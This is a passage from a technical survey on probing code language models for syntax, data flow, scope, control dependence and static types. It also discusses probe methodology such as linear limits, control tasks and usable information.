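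The binary conversion has a drawback, however. In the binary version of the four-line program, the three line breaks get the heights 6, 5 and 4, although they all play the same syntactic role of separating one statement from the next. They are ranked only because the helper nodes group the statements from the right. The probe still has to reproduce this ranking. If it puts the second line break above the first, the rebuilt `module` node covers only the first two lines. In a function with 30 statements in a row, it has to rank 29 such boundaries from first to last. Positional information in the model may help with that, but some of the missing quarter in AST-Probe's scores could come from this convention rather than from a gap in what the model represents.

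## Can data flow, scope and control dependencies be read from hidden states?

Even a perfect syntax tree omits much of what a compiler determines about a program. It shows that `print(x)` is a call with `x` as its argument, but not which assignment gave `x` its value (data flow), whether the name is still valid on that line (scope), or under what condition the line runs (control dependence). Researchers have tested code models on all three.

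Data flow has one advantage over the syntax tree as a probing target. Distances in a syntax tree change when a parser adds wrapper nodes, but Guo and colleagues point out that a program's data-flow graph stays the same under different grammars. Researchers still have to decide what counts as an edge in the graph, and their choice affects how hard the test is.

### How an extractor finds the edges

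GraphCodeBERT's training data contained 2.3 million functions, far too many to label by hand. The extractor that Microsoft released for this purpose gets the edges from the syntax tree, without running the code. It walks through the tree and keeps a table that lists, for each name, the place or places where that name last received a value. Four rules do most of the work:

- When the walk reaches a name that is already in the table, the extractor adds a "comes from" edge to every place listed there. Reading a variable doesn't change the table, so two reads in a row both link back to the same assignment and not to each other.
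- At an assignment, the extractor handles the right side first. It then links the name on the left to each variable on the right with a "computed from" edge, and overwrites the table entry for the name on the left.
- At an if-statement, the else branch starts from the table as it stood before the if. Afterwards the extractor merges the tables of all the branches, so a name can end up with several possible sources.
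- It goes through every loop twice, so that a variable read at the top of the loop can link to an assignment further down, made in the previous round.

The third rule makes a difference in a program like this:

```python
x = 1
if ready:
    x = 2
else:
    print(x)
print(x)
```

The `x` in the else branch gets one edge, to line 1. The `x` in the last line gets two, to lines 1 and 3, because either assignment may have supplied its value.

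The table stores names as plain text, and this has some odd effects. If a program calls `log(x)` and then `log(y)`, the second `log` gets a "comes from" edge to the first, because the extractor checks only that both are identifiers. It also misses real dependencies, as in this example:

```python
a = [1]
b = a
b.append(2)
print(a)
```

The program prints `[1, 2]`, so the output depends on line 3. The extractor links the `a` in line 4 only to the `a` in line 1, because line 3 doesn't mention `a`.

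Debugging research uses stricter definitions. In *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025), one step of a program's run depends on an earlier step if it reads something the earlier step wrote and no step in between wrote to the same memory location under any name. Lumos, the debugging tool presented in *Wherefore Art Thou?* (2026), likewise adds a dependency wherever two references may point to the same place in memory. By these definitions, line 4 depends on line 3. A probe that reproduced Microsoft's edges perfectly would therefore show that a model can follow names through branches and loops, but not that it can follow values through memory.

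### When names and positions are enough

In code without branches or loops, two simple rules reproduce almost all of the extractor's output. The rule for "comes from" edges links each variable that the program reads to the nearest earlier assignment to the same name. The rule for "computed from" edges links the name to the left of an equals sign to the variables on its right. These rules depend on which tokens are equal, how far apart they are and which side of an equals sign they are on. A model could encode all of this without representing data flow in any meaningful sense.

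The rules fail in the if-else example. For the `x` in the else branch, the nearest earlier assignment is `x = 2`, but the edge goes to `x = 1`. The last `x` has two edges, and the rules give only one of them. The rules also fail in loops, where the source of a value can appear after its use in the text.

Matching names alone is even cruder than looking for the nearest assignment. In an example from Troshin and Chirkova, a function introduces a variable `b`, tests it in a condition and then uses it again. The last `b` has an edge to the first but not to the one in the condition, although all three have the same name.

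The difficulty of a data-flow test depends largely on its non-edges, the pairs of variables with no data-flow edge between them. If most of these pairs have different names, such as `price` and `i`, a rule that only compares names can reject most of them. A strict test would pair each variable with earlier occurrences of the same name and require the probe to identify which one supplied the value.

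### A linear probe for data-flow edges

Troshin and Chirkova used 10,000 Java methods and the three-label linear probe described earlier. They balanced the training data by sampling about as many non-edges as edges, picking random pairs of suitable tokens such as two identifiers or two constants. The two tokens in a random pair rarely have the same name, so most of the non-edges were probably the easy kind.

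The baseline was name matching, which predicts "comes from" if the two tokens are the same and "no edge" if they differ. A rule that predicted the most frequent label for each particular pair of tokens did about as well.

Most of the models scored about the same as this baseline. GraphCodeBERT did best, which Troshin and Chirkova attribute to its training on such edges, and the English model BERT did worse than the models trained on code. For CodeT5 and PLBART, both encoder-decoder models, they reported exact error rates (the share of wrong answers at the best layer). The right-hand column covers their scope task, discussed below.

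| Model | Data-flow edges | Is the variable declared? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, encoder | 0.206 | 0.014 |
| CodeT5, decoder | 0.211 | 0.061 |
| CodeT5-small | 0.210 | 0.024 |
| PLBART, encoder | 0.214 | 0.042 |
| PLBART, decoder | 0.235 | 0.049 |
| PLBART-large | 0.216 | 0.018 |

All the models got about one data-flow pair in five wrong, and size made little difference. PLBART-large, with 400 million parameters, did slightly worse than the standard PLBART, with 140 million.

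Two methods with the same error of 0.2 can make very different mistakes. Suppose that half of the pairs are non-edges between different names, 30% are "comes from" edges between equal names, and 20% are "computed from" edges. Name matching would then have an error of 0.2 because it never predicts "computed from" and so misses all of those edges. A probe with the same error might find most of the "computed from" edges but miss many of the "comes from" edges.

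In discussing their results, Troshin and Chirkova count edge prediction among the tasks on which the models do no better than simple baselines, and they take this as a sign that the models lack an understanding of code semantics. In their conclusion, however, they say the models do contain information about data flow. The probe's design makes the negative interpretation hard to defend.

### What a sum of two scores cannot express

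A linear probe on two concatenated vectors adds a score for one token to a score for the other. Such a probe cannot recover the data flow even in the four-line program from the first section, which assigns `x` and `y` in lines 1 and 2 and prints them in lines 3 and 4. Troshin and Chirkova don't discuss this limitation, but it follows from a short derivation.

Take the probe's score for "comes from" and subtract its score for "no edge". The difference is still a sum of two parts,

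$$f(i, j) = a(h_i) + b(h_j),$$

with any constant folded into $a$. The probe can answer "comes from" only if $f$ is positive and "no edge" only if $f$ is negative. Write $x_3$ for the hidden state of the `x` in line 3, and likewise for the other variables. To get all four pairs of a read and an assignment right, the probe needs

$$\begin{aligned}
a(x_3) + b(x_1) &> 0, & \qquad a(y_4) + b(y_2) &> 0,\\
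a(x_3) + b(y_2) &< 0, & \qquad a(y_4) + b(x_1) &< 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first row gives

$$a(x_3) + a(y_4) + b(x_1) + b(y_2) > 0.$$

Adding the two in the second row gives the same four terms, but with a total below zero. They can't both be true, so the probe gets at least one of the four pairs wrong. This holds whatever the hidden states contain, even if the vector for the `x` in line 3 stores the exact line number of its source.

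The problem gets worse with more variables. Five variables, each assigned once and read once, give 25 pairs of a read and an assignment, of which 5 are edges. By the argument above, a probe that accepts both real edges for any two variables must also accept at least one of the two crossed pairs. There are ten ways to choose two of the five variables, so a probe that finds all 5 edges also reports at least 10 false ones.

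A sum can express distance, because distance is one position minus another. In the four-line program, the real edges span 8 and 9 tokens, and the crossed pairs span 5 and 12. Both pairs of spans add up to 17, as the derivation requires. A probe that scores nearby tokens higher would wrongly rank the `x` in line 3 and the `y` in line 2 as the most likely edge.

A sum can also use each token's role, by adding evidence that the program reads one token to evidence that it assigns the other. This helps a lot in Troshin and Chirkova's test, because many random pairs have the wrong roles or lie far apart, and because the test includes only about as many non-edges as edges. So a probe that can't solve the four-line program could quite possibly reach an error of 0.2.

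The name-matching baseline solves the four-line program, but the linear probe cannot. When the two get similar scores, the probe must therefore be getting at least part of its score by some means other than name matching. Similar scores don't show that the hidden states contain only names, or that they lack data flow.

To check whether two vectors match, a probe has to multiply them. If the name `x` had the vector (1, 0) and `y` had (0, 1), the dot product would be 1 for equal names and 0 for different ones, which is right for all four pairs. GraphCodeBERT's training on edges used this kind of dot product between the vectors of the variables appended to the input. The linear probe, by contrast, doesn't multiply the vectors together, and it reads the code tokens rather than the appended variables, though node alignment had trained the model to match each variable to its code token. GraphCodeBERT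 still came first, so the training must have affected the vectors of single code tokens, perhaps by making each token's role clearer.

Troshin and Chirkova also tried a three-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer, which can approximate multiplication. Its scores were close to the linear probe's on every task except data-flow edges, where it did significantly better. This pattern is expected from the derivation, since edge prediction was their only task in which the probe had to compare two tokens.

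The network may do better than the linear probe because it picks up data flow that the linear probe could not reach, or because it has learned to compare names. It has roughly 200,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 4,600 for the linear probe, and every hidden state carries some information about its own token. Karmakar and Robbes warned about this risk with complex probes, and *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) repeats the warning. Testing the network on pairs with the same name would help distinguish the two explanations.

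### Data flow in longer programs

Clustering can get around the additive limit of a single sum because it allows one label to have several clusters. For example, "edge" could have one cluster for pairs of `x`'s and another for pairs of `y`'s. Wu and colleagues applied the clustering method to data-flow edges in CodeSSM and a similar-sized transformer, as Anand and colleagues had done for earlier transformers.

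CodeSSM and the transformer did about equally well on data-flow edges in the early layers. In deeper layers CodeSSM was clearly better, peaking at layer 8, while the transformer got worse towards the final layers. So whether a model seems to represent data flow can depend on which layer one probes.

Wu and colleagues also tested inputs of different lengths, from snippets of up to 500 tokens to programs of 2,000 to 8,000. CodeSSM had trained on only 256 tokens at a time, but it predicted edges best in the longest programs, and they concluded that it captures long-range dependencies very well.

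That may be true, but the lengths are of whole programs, not edges. Programmers often use a variable a few lines after assigning it, in long files as in short ones. If the non-edges are spread over the whole program, their ends get further apart as the program grows, which makes them easier to tell from real edges. A direct test would group the edges by the number of tokens between their ends and sample non-edges of the same length.

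### Is the variable still in scope?

For their scope task, Troshin and Chirkova picked a variable declared in a Java method and inserted a statement printing it at a random later point, sometimes outside the block where the variable is declared. The probe predicts from the hidden state of the inserted name whether the variable is in scope there.

The probe makes this decision from a single vector, so the additive limit doesn't apply. If the model has compared the inserted name with its declaration and computed which blocks have closed in between, that vector may already contain the result. The error rates are 1.4% for CodeT5's encoder and 4.2% for PLBART's, far lower than for data flow. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that CodeT5 may do better because its training included tagging identifiers and predicting variable names.

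These numbers should be compared with the 90% that always answering "yes" achieves on this task. Karmakar and Robbes attribute that high baseline to the dataset's size, because 10,000 methods gave Troshin and Chirkova little room to select a balanced set of examples. Karmakar and Robbes started from 8 million methods and balanced all their own tasks, on which code models generally did worse.

The high baseline weakens some results much more than others. About 10% of the cases are undeclared variables. If all of the CodeT5 encoder's errors fell on those cases, it would still catch about 86% of them. The same worst-case calculation gives 58% for PLBART's encoder and 39% for CodeT5's decoder, despite the decoder's 93.9% accuracy. CodeT5's encoder therefore holds a good deal of information about scope, but there is much less evidence for the weaker models. Size also helped here, unlike on data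 flow. PLBART-large had an error of 1.8%, compared with 4.2% for the standard model.

The simplest shortcut, answering "undeclared" whenever a closing brace comes between the declaration and the print statement, would often be wrong, because a variable declared before a loop is still valid after it. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to keep some track of which brace closes which block. It might also use weaker hints, such as how far the inserted name is from other uses of the same variable.

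Troshin and Chirkova also masked different parts of the code before giving it to PLBART. Masking punctuation reduced performance the most on every task except predicting variable names, while masking keywords such as `if` and `for` made little difference. Since braces mark scope in Java, the punctuation result would be expected whether the model tracks scope properly or relies on a cruder rule about braces.

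### Control dependence and control flow

*Wherefore Art Thou?* says that a statement depends on a branching statement if the branch taken determines whether the program can reach the dependent statement. Lumos finds these dependencies by post-dominator analysis. One statement post-dominates another if every path from the second to the end of the program passes through the first. If one branch leads to a statement and another avoids it, the statement depends on the condition.

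In much ordinary code, control dependence follows from nesting, although early exits are an exception. For example, a line inside an if-block depends on the block's condition, and a parser can detect that dependence.

```python
def show(x):
    if x < 0:
        return None
    print(x)
```

The print statement is outside the if-block, but it runs only when `x` is not negative, so it depends on the condition. If a probe detects control dependencies only for statements nested inside the if-block, it may be picking up syntax alone.

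Ma and colleagues tested this structure in work first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024. They extracted data-dependency, control-dependency and control-flow graphs from Java and C/C++ programs. A control-flow graph links each statement to the statements that can run directly after it.

Their probe works on spans of tokens, so it first has to turn each span into one vector. It does this by attention pooling, a weighted average in which the probe learns how much each token should count. For a span $A$,

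$$r_A = \sum_{k \in A} \alpha_k h_k, \qquad \sum_{k \in A} \alpha_k = 1.$$

A multilayer classifier then receives the vectors of two spans and decides whether they are related. The correct answer for a graph with the set of edges $E$ is

$$y(A, B) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (A, B) \in E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the classifier isn't linear, it can compare the two spans in a way that Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe can't. But it can also learn shortcuts. Shared names indicate many data dependencies, and an `if` or `while` followed by an indented or bracketed block indicates many control dependencies. The useful baseline is therefore the same classifier trained on the input embeddings, which contain only names and positions.

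In code without branches, each statement leads to the next, so a probe could predict control-flow edges from position alone. Tests of control flow are therefore most informative at branches, loops and early exits, where the next statement to run may not be the next one in the text.

Ma and colleagues also test for long-range relations, which can run through several edges, with a task called inGraph. If a program computes `total` from `price`, then `bill` from `total`, and then prints `bill`, the output depends on `price`, although no single edge connects the two. Comparing the names `price` and `bill` doesn't reveal this, because they differ. A probe could still do well if related tokens tend to be close together, so a fair test needs unrelated tokens at similar distances.

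## Do code models represent static types?

Type checking draws on both syntax and data flow. To find the type of `total` in `total = price + tax`, a type checker reads the operator from the syntax tree, traces `price` and `tax` to where their values come from, and infers the type of their sum.

Researchers have studied types far less than syntax or data flow. Anand and colleagues list types among the things they could not examine because they worked only with Python. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) say in *TypeProbe* that they know of no earlier interpretability work on code models that directly targeted formal type semantics. The best evidence comes from their linear probes and from an experiment that edits hidden states to change a model's type predictions.

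### Tests that only sound like type probes

Two of the tasks by Karmakar and Robbes are detecting misspelled type names and sorting keywords into categories. A model can do either without representing the type of any variable.

Another of their tasks comes closer to testing static types. It swaps a keyword for another from the same category, such as `double` for `int`, and the probe has to tell altered methods from intact ones. The best code model, CodeT5, got 65.0%, compared with 61.5% for BERT and 50% for guessing. But the task also includes keywords that have nothing to do with types, such as `assert` and `throws`, and many swaps cause no type error. For example, Java accepts both `double rate = 2` and `int rate = 2`, so even a perfect type checker would miss some altered methods.

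### A variable called `count`

The main confound in any test of types is the variable's name. Consider this program:

```python
count = input("How many? ")
print(count * 2)
```

In Python, `input` always returns a string, so `count` is a string. If the user types 3, the program prints 33. But most variables called `count` hold integers, so a probe that relies on the name will predict "integer".

A high average score can hide this mistake. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 variables called `count`, of which 960 are integers and 40 are strings. A lookup table that gives every name its most common type is right 96% of the time without using the surrounding code. If a probe also scores 96%, only its answers on the 40 strings can show whether it does more than the table. A type probe therefore needs a name-only baseline, such as this kind of table or the same probe trained on the name's input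 embedding.

Models don't always depend on names this heavily. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests models on Python variables whose type follows from nearby literals, operations or control flow. The researchers replaced each variable's name with a neutral placeholder or a name typical of a different type, then asked models for the type. Changing the names shifted some answers, particularly for composite types, but names were not the main evidence the models needed. The test measured the models' answers rather than their hidden states, and it favoured variables whose type is easy to infer without a name.

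### Reading types from frozen models

Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on two decoder models, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama-7B. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. Names and values were random, so a probe could not learn to associate particular names with types.

Each program has two candidate functions that accept different types, and a call with part of the function's name missing. A simple case looks like this:

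```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(x):
    return len(x)

n = 42
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` fits, because `n` is an integer and `len` doesn't accept integers. Separate probes read the hidden state at the point where the model would fill in the missing part, and predict which function belongs there, the type of the argument `n`, and the type of the result `y`. The eight possible types are strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers, and lists of each.

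The scores are selectivities, in percentage points. The control probes, trained on random labels, scored about 12.5%, which is chance for eight types, so adding 12.5 to a selectivity gives the probe's approximate accuracy.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Argument: CodeLlama | Argument: SantaCoder | Result: CodeLlama | Result: SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 | 91 | 83 |
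| Python without annotations | Same | 84 | 85 | 44 | 40 |
| Python without annotations | Same, misleading names | 61 | 76 | 32 | 32 |
| Python without annotations | Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Java | Python without annotations | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |

(The 91 is higher than a control at chance would allow, so that control probe must have scored below chance, unless the figure is a slip.)

The Java scores are the least informative, because Java code contains type declarations. A probe can get the type of `y` right by recognising the `int` in `int y`. Such a probe would fail on unannotated Python, as the Java-trained probes for the result type do, with selectivities of 4 and 15.

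In Python without annotations, the probes identify the argument's type about 97% of the time. This is a strong result, but the task is fairly easy because the type of `n` is visible in the literal 42, and the model only has to carry that information from the assignment to the call. Gorgone and Carcassi did not compare the probes with a rule that reads literals, or with an untrained network.

The result type is harder, since it depends on which function the program calls. Gorgone and Carcassi treat this task as a test of whether the hidden states encode the outcome of a simple inference. The scores for Python without annotations don't require that inference. Suppose a model knew what both functions return but had no idea which one the call uses. If the eight types are equally common and the two return types are independent, the functions return the same type one time in eight. Otherwise a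 guess is right half the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 56\%.$$

CodeLlama's accuracy is about 56%, and SantaCoder's is about 52%. The probes for the missing function also had low accuracy on Python without annotations, at about 62% for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where guessing gets 50%.

The test with misleading names is more convincing. Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable a name containing a wrong type, so that a string might be called `var_int`. Accuracy on the argument's type fell to about 74% for CodeLlama and 88% for SantaCoder, whereas a probe that followed the names would have got every answer wrong. The probes had trained on random names, so they could not have learned that `int` in a name suggests an integer. The drop therefore probably means that a variable's name affects how the models themselves represent its type, although unfamiliar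 names could also change the hidden states in other ways. Misleading names lowered the scores even when annotations stated the correct type.

The probes also transferred between languages. After training on unannotated Python, without any Java declarations, they recovered argument types in Java with a selectivity of 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama. Some of this may come from literals, since numbers and quoted strings look the same in both languages. Lists look different, with `["a", "b"]` in Python written as `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. In unannotated Python, the probes often identified a value as a list more reliably than they identified the type of its elements.

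### How a harmless edit changes a predicted type

A probe can show that a model contains type information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) examines whether it does by looking at the model's output. The paper studies two sizes of StarCoderBase, and the published version (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) covers five models, including CodeLlama and Qwen 2.5 Coder.

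They started with real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker. Both languages let programmers annotate some variables and leave others without a type. Lucchetti and Guha removed one annotation, asked the model to fill it in, and kept the cases it got right. For example, a model should fill the gap here with `str`, because the function calls `lower` on the argument:

```python
def is_palindrome(s: ___):
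    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

They then made random edits, one after another, until the model gave a different answer. An edit could rename a function's argument, rename a class or other user-defined type, give a built-in type a new name, or delete another annotation. None of these edits changes what the program does or which type is correct. In one 70-line Python file, renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the model predict `Repository` instead of the correct type, `dict`.

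Failures like this suggest that the model relied on the name. Lucchetti and Guha argue instead that the model has a robust way of predicting types, but that unusual code fails to activate it. To test this, they tried to activate it from inside the model.

### Steering a model back to the right type

Each original program $p^+$ and its edited version $p^-$ form a pair. Lucchetti and Guha ran both through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the predicted type. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference over all pairs in a set $D$:

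$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)\in D} \big(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\big),$$

where $A_\ell(p)$ is the recorded hidden state for program $p$. They then added the vector to the hidden states of edited programs that had played no part in computing it, usually at five neighbouring layers. Without steering, the model gets all of these programs wrong, so every correct answer is a gain.

In the 2025 version, steering corrected 50 to 60% of the TypeScript errors when the programs could contain any of the edits, and up to 80% when only type names had changed. It worked best in the later middle layers. The 2024 version has exact figures for StarCoderBase-1B on Python, given here as the percentage of errors corrected:

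| Edits | Vector from Python | Vector from TypeScript | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 | 38 | 13 |
| Delete annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Any of the edits | 36 | 27 | 16 |

The random vectors are a control, because any disturbance might push a model from its wrong answer to its second choice, which will sometimes be right. Random vectors corrected between 10 and 20% of the errors in this way, so only the gain beyond that is evidence for the steering vector. Lucchetti and Guha also compared steering with putting two worked examples in the prompt, which almost always corrected fewer errors.

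The vector transfers well between languages when only type names have changed. A TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the errors in Python, and a Python vector corrected 77% in TypeScript, slightly more than TypeScript's own vector. The transfer was weaker when all the edits were allowed. A Python vector then corrected 34% of the TypeScript errors, compared with 51% for TypeScript's own vector.

### What steering adds to a probe

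Steering changes the hidden states and checks whether the output changes too, so unlike a probe it gives evidence about use.

The steering vector can't be supplying the correct types, because every program gets the same vector. In the 2025 test sets of 100 programs, no type was the right answer more than four times, so a vector that pushed the model towards one type, such as `str`, could correct at most 4% of the errors. To correct half of them, the model must get the particular type from the program or from its own memory. But the experiment doesn't show where the hidden states hold that type, so it can't replace a probe.

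The vector might be helping a model recall an annotation from its training data rather than infer the type. Lucchetti and Guha say that most of the models had trained on the original files, and an edited file still shares most of its text with the original. Gorgone and Carcassi avoid this problem by generating new programs.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the edit. Renaming variables removes the kind of clue shown in the `count` example. With this edit, the steering vector corrected 24% of the errors, compared with 17% for a random vector. The larger StarCoderBase-7B shows a similar pattern in Python, with 20% compared with 11%. These results are only weak evidence that the two models have a way to predict types that doesn't depend on the original variable names.

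Renamed types gave the best results, but the vector could partly be correcting for odd placeholder names such as `Type0`. That would also help explain the transfer between languages, if the edits introduced similar placeholders in both. A stricter control would use pairs in which the same kinds of edits left the model's answer unchanged. A vector computed from those pairs would capture the effect of unusual names without the effect of the mistake.

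Steering did not make types more precise, either. Some predictions counted as wrong passed the type checker but were vaguer than the original annotation, such as `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. Across models and edits, steering worked less well when more of the wrong predictions were of this kind, with a correlation of −0.687.

### Models trained to predict types

Much more research has gone into training models to predict types than into probing for them. In *Learning Type Inference for Enhanced Dataflow Analysis*, Seidel, Baker Effendi and colleagues (2023) trained CodeTIDAL5, a model built from the 220-million-parameter CodeT5+, which got 71.27% of types right on a large TypeScript benchmark. Because this training changed the model's weights, the result, like C-BERT's on syntax labels, shows that a model can learn the task but doesn't show that it already had the information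 after pre-training.

The errors of such predictors are still useful for designing probes. On another TypeScript dataset, CodeTIDAL5 was 79.77% accurate on the 100 most common built-in types but only 53.20% accurate on user-defined ones. In one project that defined no classes, it gave a variable called `customer` the type `Customer`. Seidel and colleagues count this as a useful guess because their tool looks for sensitive data and they wanted it to learn from naming habits, but anyone evaluating a type probe should count it as an error.

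### What a sound type probe needs

To show that a code model represents static types, a probe should beat a baseline that uses only names, and it should still work when the names are neutral or misleading. The tested code also shouldn't contain the answer in an annotation or a nearby literal. *TypeProbe* controls for names well, but it has no user-defined types, and a literal in its Python programs can reveal the argument's type.

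User-defined types need a different kind of question, because a classifier trained on eight labels cannot name a class it has never seen. The probe could instead predict whether two expressions have the same type. Researchers could train it on pairs involving `Invoice` and `Customer`, then test it on `Shipment` and `Route`. As with data-flow edges, the probe would have to multiply the two hidden states instead of adding separate scores, for example with a learned matrix $W$:

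$$s(i, j) = h_i^{\top} W h_j.$$

It would also need pairs with different variable names, so that it can't succeed by matching the names.

A further check would be to make small edits that change a variable's type and see whether the probe's prediction changes too, as a good probe's should. For example, replacing `input("How many? ")` with `int(input("How many? "))` changes `count` from a string to an integer but leaves its name and almost all of the surrounding code the same.

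*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) uses such edits to test probes for variables' roles, such as holding the highest or lowest value found so far, rather than their types. The probes had a mean average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for giving every variable the same score. When an edit removed a variable's role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81 to 88% of the time, but they still classified 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the role.

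## How much of a probe's score comes from the code model?

A parser builds a syntax tree from the source text alone, and data-flow extractors and type checkers also work from the text. The text therefore contains every answer that these probes learn to give, as does any encoding that preserves the full text, including the vectors of a model with random weights. The code model may have derived the answer from the text, the probe may have learned to derive it, or a single token may make the answer so obvious that little computation was needed.

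### Why the hidden states must contain the tree

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this point precise for human language. They define probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the hidden states $R$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

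A model computes $R$ from the text $S$, and computation can't add information about $T$ that wasn't in $S$. The model also loses no information if it gives every text its own vectors, because one could then in principle recover the text from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since two different texts are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same real numbers. So $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

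English sentences can be ambiguous, so the text may leave some doubt about $T$. Valid code has exactly one tree under a given parser. That makes $H(T \mid S)$ zero, and

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S) = H(T).$$

By this measure, CodeBERT's hidden states contain the whole syntax tree, but an untrained CodeBERT's do too, so the measure doesn't distinguish a good code model from a useless one.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop preferring simple probes. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also rejected the worry that a probe might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the vectors, because the two can't be told apart in terms of mutual information.

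In experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, large probes got little more information from multilingual BERT than from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about the grammatical relations between words. In several languages the estimated gain was negative, although the true gain can't be. They attribute this to limited training data, which kept the probes from extracting everything the vectors contain. So even these probes partly measured how hard the information is to extract.

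### What a limited probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information assumes unlimited computation, including whatever is needed to break the cipher. But the plain version is far more useful. They concluded that probes should not estimate mutual information.

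They relied instead on a definition by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$ can use. If $f[R]$ is the probability distribution that a function $f$ predicts from the vectors, then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

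The first formula measures how much uncertainty remains when using the best predictor in the family. If the family consists of linear functions, a linear probe estimates this quantity. Computation can create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. For example, the text `x = a * b + c` already determines how the expression is grouped, but a model can make that grouping usable by giving each token a vector from which a linear map can recover it.

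*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that when a property is encoded in a highly non-linear way, the total information can be high while the linearly usable information is low. Troshin and Chirkova's linear data-flow probe is an extreme case, since it can't reliably match reads to assignments whatever the hidden states contain.

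Pimentel and colleagues themselves suggested that future work should properly define ease of extraction, so the two sides are closer than they appear. For code, measuring ease is almost the only option, because the total information is known before the experiment starts. But ease is relative, so an F1 of 0.75 means little without the scores the same probe gets from other vectors.

### Token identity, untrained layers and English

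The simplest baselines use only the identity of each token. Researchers train the same probe on the input embeddings, or use a lookup table that gives each token its most common label. If the probe on the hidden states does clearly better than these baselines, its score can't come from token identity alone.

Many syntax labels follow directly from a keyword. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), linear probes distinguished between 24 syntax-tree constructs that have their own keywords, with 97.6 to 99.7% accuracy at each of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. One would expect accuracy this high and steady from the first layer if the probe were recognising the word `while`, so it is weak evidence that the model has parsed anything.

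Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide real knowledge. Suppose that the token alone settles 95% of the labels, and that a hidden state holds only what is needed for the other 5%. A probe on that hidden state would score far below the baseline, although the hidden state contains exactly the part that requires context. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline vector $B$ to both probes:

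$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, 0]).$$

The first probe's input is $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, and the second's is $B$ joined to a row of zeros. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, an English model. Hewitt and colleagues used this method and found that only the part already available from the word itself faded, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

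In the 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a probe for syntax-tree nodes did best in the earliest layers and worse in the middle ones. The middle layers may hold less information about syntax, or only less about which token is which. Giving the probe the input embedding as well could distinguish these explanations.

A probe can gain accuracy even from an untrained model, whose layers mix neighbouring vectors at random and so give each token some information about its surroundings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this gain on the language model ELMo. In naming the grammatical relation between two words, the probe got 80.9% right from the word vectors, 90.3% after a random layer and 94.0% after the trained layer. Random mixing therefore accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. In naming the type of a phrase,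 it accounted for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. The benefit varies so much between tasks that researchers have to measure it for each one.

The third comparison is with a model trained on ordinary text, such as BERT. It shows how much of the score can come from general language training, without special training on code.

### Control tasks

None of these comparisons directly measures what the probe can learn by itself. Like Pimentel and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Hewitt and Liang therefore test the probe on labels that the model can't have learned.

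For each distinct token, they draw one random label and use it wherever the token occurs. Applied to the four-line program, with the construct directly above each token as the real label, the first and third lines might look like this:

| Token | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| `x` in line 1 | assignment | call |
| `=` in line 1 | assignment | arguments |
| `1` in line 1 | assignment | assignment |
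| `print` in line 3 | call | arguments |
| `x` in line 3 | arguments | call |

The real label of `x` depends on context, while its control label is always "call". There is no rule behind the control labels, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each token and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

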